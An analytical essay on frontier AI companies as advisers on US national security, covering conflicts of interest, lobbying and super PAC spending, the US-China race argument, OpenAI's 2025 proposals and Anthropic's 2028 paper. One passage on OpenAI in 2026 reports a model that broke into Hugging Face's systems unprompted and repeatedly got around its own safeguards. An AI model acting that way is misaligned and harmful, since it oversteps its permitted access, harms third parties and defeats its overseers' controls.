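# AI companies as authors of national security strategy, and their conflicts of interest

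## Why AI companies write about national security, and what a conflict of interest is

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also advise governments on national security. They publish papers and essays on how the United States should compete with China, which chips American firms should be allowed to sell abroad, what the law should require of AI developers and how fast the technology should advance. A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A *company strategy paper* is any public document in which a company or its head advises a government on national security or on relations with rival states. Suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia write them too. These companies know things that governments do not, and they gain or lose money depending on whether governments follow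 their advice.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, for example, collects its advice to governments on a web page titled *Policy*. It asks for strict export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and for protection of American models against copying by foreign rivals. It argues that the political systems that lead in AI will shape the rules for it, and that elected governments should be the ones to do so. On the same page, Anthropic describes its products for governments, including Claude Gov, a version for US national security customers.

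An official at the Commerce Department, which administers US export controls, has to decide what to do with Anthropic's advice. The argument may well be right, but the measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the official cannot tell from the text whether Anthropic would argue the same way if it had nothing to sell.

Following the dispute takes a few technical and legal terms:

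- *Compute* is the advanced chips, and the processing power they give, with which developers train AI models and then run them for customers.
- *Export controls* are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad, here mainly AI chips, chipmaking machines and AI models. The first Trump administration restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China. The Biden administration extended those limits and added the advanced chips themselves.
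- *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, which can copy part of its ability at lower cost. Developers routinely distill their own models. The quarrel is over Chinese developers who, according to the American companies, do it to Claude or GPT without permission.
- An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed.
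- *Preemption* is a federal law's overriding of state laws on the same subject. It matters because California and New York have passed AI laws of their own, and some companies want a single national rule instead.

### Why governments listen

A few companies have much of the information a government would like about AI, and their staff test new models before anyone else sees them. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a Stanford podcast from the summer of 2026, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, estimated that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and said the lead would probably be closer to 18 months without distillation. Sasha Baker, who holds the same post at OpenAI, guessed that the lead was around six months and said Chinese researchers would have very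 capable models even without distillation.

The difference between six months and 18 months matters a good deal to a defense planner. But the evidence on distillation is in the companies' own usage records, and as Baker pointed out, each company can see only what happens on its own platform. An agency that wanted to check the 18-month figure would have to ask the companies for the data.

It would also need people able to do the checking. *Law Proofing the Future*, by the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), draws on earlier work by Gary Marchant, who found that agencies lack the legal authority, expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively. This is one reason they seek guidance from experts in the industry they regulate. Some of the government's former experts now work in that industry. Baker was acting under-secretary of defense for policy, and Chhabra coordinated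 the Biden administration's strategy for technology competition with China.

Both of them now explain to governments what AI will soon be able to do and where the dangers are, and also help governments use it. For Chhabra, that help explicitly includes getting the best technology into officials' hands. Anthropic has given all three branches of the US government access to Claude, signed agreements with Britain and Australia, and built a pilot assistant for the British government's website. An agency that relies on a company's model for daily work has an extra reason to stay on good terms with the company, and probably to listen to it.

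Companies give this advice in several ways. They file comments when an agency asks for views on a planned policy, send executives to testify before Congress, circulate draft bills among legislators and staff, and employ lobbyists. Companies, executives and investors also give money to political groups. Company heads write essays too. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published one in favor of *pacing*, deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development. Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Anyone can read an essay and dispute it, but outsiders seldom see a draft bill before it has had some influence, and they almost never hear what a lobbyist said in a meeting.

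### Conflict of interest, and what it is not

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave a widely used account of conflicts of interest in a 1993 article about medicine. He distinguishes the primary interest, which a professional's role exists to serve, from secondary interests such as income or reputation. For a physician the primary interest is the patient's health, and for a researcher it is the validity of the results. A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which a secondary interest could improperly influence a judgment that others rely on, whether or not it does. The secondary interest is usually legitimate. Physicians may earn a living, for example, but their fees should not determine their diagnoses.

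Thompson's distinction fits companies imperfectly. A physician has a duty to the patient, but an ordinary company has no duty to give anyone impartial advice about China, and everyone expects it to look after its profits. The distinction starts to apply when a company offers itself as an adviser. Anthropic tells readers that it works with governments so that AI policy rests on "the best available evidence". This invites readers to rely on its judgment, which makes the soundness of its advice the primary interest.

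Anthropic is unusual because its legal form includes both kinds of interest. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the filing that a US company makes before selling shares to the public, explains that the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors, which gives the public purpose some protection. The conflict remains because the company still has stockholders to satisfy and pays its staff partly in stock, and because outsiders cannot observe how it balanced these interests in any particular paper.

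People often confuse a conflict of interest with bias, bad faith or error, and Chhabra's 18-month estimate shows the difference. The conflict already exists because Anthropic sells models that compete with the ones it accuses of copying, and officials may act on the estimate. The estimate would be biased if this interest had influenced it, perhaps without Chhabra noticing, through a generous assumption about how much Chinese developers gain from the answers they collect. It would be in bad faith if Chhabra believed a smaller number and gave the larger one. It would be an error if it were simply wrong, which can happen to a disinterested academic too. An official can quickly establish the conflict from public documents, but showing bias requires an independent estimate for comparison, and showing bad faith requires evidence of what Chhabra believed at the time.

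So a claim can be true even if the company making it profits from it. Chhabra also argues that a shortage of compute holds Chinese developers back, which supports the export controls Anthropic wants. As evidence, Chhabra cites complaints about the shortage from the heads of Chinese AI labs. An official can look up those complaints without trusting Anthropic, though people who want more chips have their own reasons to complain. The company's profit matters more when a claim can't be checked this way and its word is most of the evidence.

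A company's interests can also conflict with its stated position. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who worked on screening foreign investment, wrote days after the September calls for a slowdown that AI company leaders may sincerely believe in going slower and still face a strong market incentive to do the opposite. AI stocks fell that week. Martin treats the incentive as a reason to doubt that the slowdown will happen, not to doubt the warning.

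While a conflict of interest concerns the adviser, *regulatory capture* concerns the body that receives the advice. It is the process by which an industry comes to steer the rules or agencies that should govern it. In the classic statement of the idea, the economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Dickinson explains the mechanism with an older argument from Mancur Olson. A rule's benefits go to a few firms, each with enough at stake to fight for it, while its costs are spread so thinly over the public that hardly anyone organizes against it. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to existing general law. One can accept the mechanism but reject that conclusion, because some parties also benefit from leaving the law alone.

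A company with an obvious conflict of interest may persuade nobody, and then there is no capture. Capture also doesn't always produce lax rules. Requirements to test models and publish the results cost a large developer little relative to its sales and might keep smaller rivals out. Federal preemption would spare the same developer from following differing state laws. A critic can therefore suspect capture both when a company asks for regulation and when it resists.

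### What the companies sell, and what they depend on

Anthropic's finances are unusually easy to see because it has just gone public. On November 18, 2026, it priced its initial public offering of 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the offering and a private placement together raised about $119.5 billion before expenses.

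Anthropic's filing of November 2 covers the third quarter, when revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company has also committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. These commitments make sense only if sales keep growing fast, so a policy that held growth back for long would hurt Anthropic badly.

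In its IPO filing, Anthropic also warns investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It adds that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning Nolan (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Lawyers put nearly every conceivable risk into such filings, partly to protect against lawsuits, so these passages deserve only modest weight.

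OpenAI is still private and discloses less. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion after postponing a public listing until 2027 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Its operating loss for the quarter was more than $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026), so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in. OpenAI therefore needs investors to keep believing in its growth. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it delayed the listing because of safety concerns. OpenAI had also fallen behind Anthropic by some measures earlier in the year, and an outsider cannot tell which reason mattered more.

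Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and could survive if AI models did badly for a decade. Nvidia sells the chips that much of the industry runs on. The two policy columns in the table below are inferences from each company's business, not positions it has taken.

| Company | What it sells, and to whom | What it depends on | Policies likely to raise its income | Policies likely to lower it |
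|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions and advertising to consumers; models and agents to businesses (now most of its revenue) and governments | New capital from investors; compute | Preemption; faster permits for data centers and power; action against distillation; government contracts | Long limits on training or releasing models; limits on data centers |
| Anthropic | Claude, largely to businesses and programmers, also to consumers and governments | Compute, some of it on expensive short-term terms; fast growth to cover its commitments | Chip export controls; action against distillation; faster permits; government contracts | Long limits on training or releasing models; loss of government customers |
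| Google | Advertising; cloud computing; Gemini models | Advertising revenue; its own data centers and chips | Preemption; faster permits; limits on Chinese rivals | Antitrust remedies; limits on data centers or on cloud sales abroad |
| Meta | Advertising on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp; AI assistants | Users' attention; compute | Preemption; light rules on consumer AI | Strict privacy or child-safety laws |
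| Nvidia | AI chips and systems to cloud companies, AI developers and governments | Contract chipmakers in Asia; a few very large customers | Looser export controls; data center construction; wide use of open-weight models, which also need chips | Tighter export controls; pacing, if it cut spending on compute |

The companies' interests differ on some policies. Tighter controls on chip exports would reduce Nvidia's sales but would probably help Anthropic, because its Chinese rivals would have less compute. The controls might also leave more chips for American buyers. But all five companies want roughly the same thing on data center permits, so their agreement adds little to the case for it.

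### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group. The group puts the three companies' total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology firm, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple its earlier level, while OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Google about $6.5 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting.

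The published counts of lobbying spending do not quite agree. The watchdog's percentages imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spent $3.17 million combined and that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia, which is hard to reconcile with that total. The counts may treat fees to outside lobbying firms differently. These sums are tiny compared with the companies' sales. Anthropic takes in $7.5 million in about an hour. Lobbying budgets are therefore a poor measure of how much a company stands to gain or lose from a policy.

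Campaign spending is larger, and most of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two opposed networks.

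Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that preempt state laws. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million and ended the elections with just over $20 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and other large gifts came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Anthropic is a major backer of the rival network, Public First, which favors stricter safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). OpenAI is thus connected to Leading the Future mainly through individuals and investors, whereas some of Anthropic's support for Public First came from the company itself.

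Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation have spent money on elections, although Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

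## OpenAI's 2025 proposals to the US government and the history of the race argument

Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president helped fund, has promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The promise rests on the *race argument*, the claim that the US and China are competing for AI leadership and that winning must take priority over other policy aims. Technology companies have used this argument for nearly a decade, and OpenAI built its advice to the second Trump administration around it.

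*When the Chips are Down*, a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the history of the race argument. One of them drew on the study for Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Critics of the argument also have connections to AI companies and policymaking. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funded two think tanks that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's China policy. The article criticizes that network too, which makes it somewhat easier to trust.

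### The argument before 2025

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Sam Altman was already warning American intelligence officials that year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asking for billions of dollars in government funding so that OpenAI could keep up, according to New Yorker reporting cited by Transformer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match or outperform humans at most cognitive tasks. One official later concluded that the claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI was then a nonprofit without a commercial product, so its secondary interest was funding rather than profit.

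Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the race argument to defend the company in 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. Orrin Hatch asked him what kind of regulation would not help. Zuckerberg accepted that companies should get special consent for features such as face recognition, but said they also needed room to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" (VentureBeat, *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems*). His private notes, which a photographer captured, included a blunter line to use if he was asked about breaking up Facebook, "break up strengthens Chinese companies", as quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies.

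For a while, the main use of the race argument was still to oppose antitrust measures. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Facebook, Google and Amazon published a paper arguing that several competition bills posed national security dangers. Twelve former senior defense officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. The Biden administration had already rejected this reasoning in an executive order that July, which called for more competition as the answer to foreign monopolies. Meanwhile, as the AI Now Institute points out, China's regulators were taking antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China leaves its big companies alone.

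The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, around 2021 and 2022, Washington's general worry about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a worry about what China could do if it got to AGI first. In its strongest form, the argument was that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently fired, made that case in a widely read essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and energy, then started a hedge fund that invested in energy companies, chips and data centers. The fund had reached $45 billion when it collapsed in July 2026, according to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026). Aschenbrenner may have invested because he believed what he wrote, so the fund is poor evidence of bad faith,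 and its collapse doesn't show that he was wrong about China.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Whether that was plausible depended on how much delay the tests would cause, and the leading developers already did some testing of their own.

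Politicians had picked up the argument by then. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), industry witnesses at the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 linked unfettered AI development to American values, and several senators adopted the link. This suggests that the witnesses may have influenced the senators, but senators had worried about China for years, and the order in which people spoke at the hearings doesn't show who persuaded whom.

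Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post on January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration. Scale used it to tell the new president that "America must win the AI war". *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the advertisement pointed readers to a five-point plan for more federal investment in AI. Wang, the company's founder and chief executive, closes the accompanying letter by offering Scale as a partner. He also asks agencies to work out where AI may need new rules, so the letter does not simply oppose regulation.

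Companies and investors have thus used the same premise to argue against antitrust law, privacy rules and safety testing, and for military spending. Anthropic and Nvidia even use it on opposite sides of the dispute over chip controls. Anthropic wants tighter controls so that America stays ahead, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. So even if the premise is true, an official can't determine from it which policy to choose.

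### OpenAI's five requests

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the company's proposals on March 13, 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, the 15-page document mentions China more than 30 times, and in connection with every proposal. Lehane writes that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the US by 2030. As evidence he cites R1, a model released in January by the Chinese company DeepSeek. He thought R1 was at best on par with several American models, but that it showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

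All five groups of requests would have helped OpenAI commercially. That alone is no reason to reject them, so it is worth asking whether the security reason for each would still justify it if OpenAI gained nothing.

**Preemption.** Lehane asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state rules on the security of frontier models, and named SB 1047 as an example. In exchange, companies could join a "purely voluntary" partnership overseen by the Commerce Department. They would tell the government about risks and new capabilities, and receive classified threat intelligence, liability protection and an easier route to government contracts. His security argument was that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures could burden only American companies.

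OpenAI stood to save compliance costs and reduce its legal exposure. Even if it gained nothing, the reason it gave would support a single national standard, because following many different state rules takes effort without adding much safety. That reason would not support making the standard voluntary. The state rules that Lehane wanted to displace were about security, and an official worried about the misuse of powerful models would want their replacement to be binding. The figure of 781 bills also exaggerates the burden, since many never pass. Sharing threat intelligence makes sense regardless of who profits.

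The argument about racing China supports OpenAI's copyright request less well than its other requests. Lehane wanted the government to defend training on copyrighted works as fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's permission. He also asked it to resist stricter rules abroad and to weigh in on pending lawsuits where necessary. He argued that Chinese developers would use the data regardless, and that if Americans could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI was defending copyright suits from The New York Times and others at the time, and a broad reading of fair use would spare it damages and license fees.

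If American developers do need the data, that is a reason to give them access to it, but not to make the access free. Congress could let them train on any published work at a set rate, so OpenAI would pay more but lose no data. The fees would leave less money for chips and make American developers somewhat less competitive, but that is far from losing the race. Chinese developers also face a shortage of compute, which extra data only partly makes up for.

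**Export policy.** In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers according to how freely they could buy American AI chips. Lehane proposed keeping the tiers but moving more countries into the top one, which would have no national caps on compute. China would stay in the bottom tier, with controls possibly extended to more kinds of chips, and the US would coordinate global bans on Huawei chips. The security argument is that countries that build on American systems will not build on Chinese ones. OpenAI would also gain customers and face fewer competitors. Lehane openly recommended "a commercial growth lens" and divided the world into total and serviceable markets, as companies do when planning sales.

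Much of this proposal would make sense even without the commercial gain, since a government that wanted to limit Chinese influence would also want its allies to use American technology. Lehane also attached conditions that would burden companies like OpenAI, such as security for model weights (the trained parameters) and checks on staff. But a country could reach the top tier partly by committing to use AI in ways that promote its citizens' freedoms, and such a commitment is hard to verify. A larger top tier also gives smugglers more places to divert chips to China, even though Lehane wanted to admit only countries where that risk was fairly low. An official with no commercial interest would probably expand the top tier more slowly.

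Lehane warned that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure and would go to Chinese-backed projects if the US did not move fast. He asked for quicker permits, exemptions from environmental review, and a law to speed up transmission lines, which can take ten years or more to complete. He also supported loans, tax credits and government purchase guarantees. He suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put some orders ahead of others, to get turbines and transformers to data centers sooner. OpenAI had a very large stake in these proposals, since by October OpenAI (2025) was telling the same office that Stargate, its data center program, had nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity and would invest over $400 billion in three years.

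The security argument supports faster permits and new power lines fairly well, because a shortage of electricity would hold back every American developer and data centers on American soil are easier to protect. The security argument for public money is weaker. If hundreds of billions of private dollars are already waiting, a lack of capital is probably not the main obstacle, though Lehane says that newcomers find it harder to raise. Giving data centers priority would also make other buyers of transformers wait longer, perhaps including utilities that need them for the grid. One suggestion in this part, that AI companies be required to provide public universities with meaningful amounts of compute, would have cost OpenAI money.

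**Government adoption.** A company must usually pass a security review called FedRAMP before it can sell cloud services to federal agencies. Lehane said this takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial standards. He asked for a faster route, temporary waivers so that agencies could try AI tools on real data, quicker security clearances for AI companies, and government-funded models trained on classified material. He justified these requests by citing China's ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and military. If the government agreed to them, OpenAI would gain customers and paid projects.

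Slow purchasing hurts the government whoever the seller is, so a disinterested official might well want the review shortened. The waivers are harder to defend on security grounds because they would expose government data to products that had not finished the review. Lehane wrote that there was "no clear evidence" that the longer process gave more protection, but he was speaking for a vendor that had to go through it. He suggested, as one criterion for the faster route, that a company's own model rank in the top 20 on a recognized benchmark. That would favor developers like OpenAI, and a good benchmark score is weak evidence of how well a company protects data.

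### What the government did

The Trump administration published its Action Plan on July 23, 2025, with more than 90 policy actions. Its first line places the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The administration's promises all resemble what Lehane asked for. It said it would remove regulatory barriers, speed up infrastructure projects, discourage state AI rules and buy AI faster, especially for the Defense Department.

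The plan matches OpenAI's proposals less closely on exports and copyright. In May the administration had announced that it would scrap the diffusion rule, including its tiers, instead of amending it as OpenAI wanted. But it shared OpenAI's broader aim. According to Phenomenal World (2025), its new priority was to export the whole American "AI technology stack" of chips, data storage and models. The plan left out copyright, although Trump said in a speech on the day of its release that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article they used.

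In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to make some federal funding depend on states' compliance. The order went further against the states than the plan had, but it fell short of the preemption OpenAI wanted. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress can enact such preemption.

These matches are weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the policy. Many others also offered advice, as the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025) shows. Just Security lists Google, Anthropic and the Business Roundtable among them, and Scale AI also asked the government to promote American AI abroad. Several officials came from the same investor circles. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's top AI appointees,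 had been a managing director at Scale AI. Some ideas went from the administration to OpenAI. On financing, Lehane endorsed "solutions already proposed by this Administration".

The order in which the ideas appeared doesn't establish how much OpenAI influenced policy. GZERO Media's *OpenAI offers its vision to Washington* reported that OpenAI had published several of the requests, including special zones with faster permits, in an "economic blueprint" during Joe Biden's last week in office. OpenAI therefore did not simply copy them from the new administration. Lehane's proposed "Compact for AI", an agreement among allies on supply chains and capital, resembles the later American initiative Pax Silica, but HIIA's *Pax Silica* traces that initiative to a 2020 program. Only drafts or records of meetings could show what OpenAI changed. The public record suggests a modest effect, since OpenAI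 mostly got what the administration was already inclined to do and failed to save the diffusion rule, which the administration disliked.

### OpenAI's position in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the White House was preparing a voluntary framework for approving frontier models before their release. In July Altman went to Washington to seek speedy approval for OpenAI's most powerful model, according to *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026). The model had disproved an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture, but it had also broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to, and had repeatedly got around its own safeguards. Lehane had offered voluntary cooperation in 2025 in exchange for relief from state law, and a voluntary federal process could now delay an OpenAI product.

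Altman's public proposals had become broader by then. In April he called for a "New Deal" to address superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and critics quoted by Fortune dismissed OpenAI's ideas as cover for "regulatory nihilism". The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in October he told employees about three paths the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. That path would be a contest between companies as much as between countries. In November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

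Sasha Baker's guess that the United States leads China by six months suggests that OpenAI still treats China as a close competitor. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA as foreign spies target AI developers. These hires suggest that OpenAI takes the threat seriously, although the theft of its models would hurt its business whether or not it harmed the country.

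### Is China racing toward AGI?

Chinese and American companies compete in AI, but the strong race argument also depends on the claim that China is trying to reach AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers this story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) also calls it misleading.

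Chinese policy documents mostly support the skeptics. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It promotes AI applications across industry, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan of March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but that wording commits the government to little. The Chinese term for AGI is also less loaded than the English one and can suggest a technology with many uses, like electricity. The government has made no concerted move to centralize compute, which a serious state-led AGI project would require.

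Chinese developers also appear to be spending less than American ones in pursuit of AGI. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese developers that say they want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, including its public offering, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The comparison is a bit unfair because Zhipu is a start-up and OpenAI has one of the world's richest backers, and it leaves out Chinese giants such as Alibaba that can pay for AI from their own revenue. But American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centers. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines instead. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI at all, and argue that it will need a body that can act in the world.

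There is also some evidence that China is pursuing AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites in its notes a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan of AI investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the US over security concerns. The investment could pay for factory automation as easily as for AGI, but the travel advice suggests that Beijing regards what these people know as a strategic asset. China could also have a secret program that its public plans don't mention, although one as large as American developers think necessary would need so many chips that it would probably be hard to hide.

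Believers in the race can reply that China's intentions matter less than its position. Its developers are perhaps six to nine months behind and have far less money. If AGI comes from the methods that American companies now use, China could have it soon afterward, even if its leaders never set out to get it. China's low spending may also be due more to a lack of chips than a lack of ambition, since the US has restricted sales of the best chips since 2022. Governments can also change their minds quickly. Senior Biden officials, for example, became much more concerned about AGI only after ChatGPT appeared.

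This is a good reply, and it justifies keeping advanced chips from China and protecting American models from theft. It gives less support to the requests that companies have most often attached to the race argument. With a six-month lead, the US could spend a few weeks on a safety test and still be ahead. If Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models, as Anthropic says, then faster American progress also gives them better models to copy.

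Acting on the premise could also help make it true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story takes hold. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there complained that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

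## Anthropic's 2026 paper on AI competition with China

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper the company released on May 14, makes a more careful version of the race argument. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest over who will shape the rules for AI. It still uses the word elsewhere in the paper. The paper came out during Donald Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip licenses and access to cloud computing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

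Dario Amodei had been making much the same case since October 2024, when his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and share the benefits with countries that joined. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, he published an essay defending export controls. It contrasted a future in which China keeps up with one in which America is well ahead, and the 2028 paper has the same structure.

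Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing about AI, published a detailed reply in ChinAI about two weeks later, titled *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and disputes seven of the company's assumptions, some much more convincingly than others.

### The premises, the scenarios and the recommendations

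Anthropic doesn't number its premises, but the argument depends on six of them:

1. Transformative AI, which Anthropic pictures as a "country of geniuses in a data center", will have arrived by 2028.
2. Compute is the decisive input. China has the talent, energy and data but too few chips, and cleverer algorithms can't make up for the shortage because discovering them also takes compute.
3. Armed forces can put new AI capabilities to use within weeks.
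4. Authoritarian governments that lead in AI will use it to repress people on a much larger scale, because they will no longer need human enforcers, and will shape the world's rules for it. The Chinese Communist Party is the government best placed to do this.
5. If the US and its allies cut off China's access to American chips and models, they may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.
6. A lead that large would make it easier to cooperate with China on safety, whereas a close contest would push companies and governments to skip precautions.

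In Anthropic's first scenario for 2028, governments have followed this advice. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a major advance, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies sell to a few autocracies and hardly anyone else, and Washington has more leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

In the second scenario, which follows from inaction, Chinese developers continue to smuggle chips, rent compute abroad and distill American models. China adopts AI across its economy and military faster than the United States does. Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread through poorer countries, running on older Chinese chips that China can spare because it has American ones at home.

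This second scenario is milder than Anthropic's opening summary of it. The summary describes Chinese companies as "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself their models are still a few months behind, roughly where they are today. Anthropic is therefore mostly warning against the present gap lasting until 2028, when it expects the same gap to matter far more. This makes its premises about timing and military use especially important.

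Anthropic recommends that the US government close the gaps in export controls by stopping smuggling, ending Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centers, and tightening the limits on chipmaking equipment. It also wants the government to punish distillation and to let American developers share information about it, perhaps with a law stating that the practice is illegal. Finally, it supports the Trump administration's efforts to sell American AI hardware and models abroad. Unlike OpenAI in its 2025 letter, Anthropic doesn't ask for preemption, copyright exemptions, or public money for data centers in the paper.

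### How soon, and how fast would armies use it?

Ding first points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and that in May 2026 Anthropic expected it by 2028. He says he has heard since 2017 that such AI is two years away.

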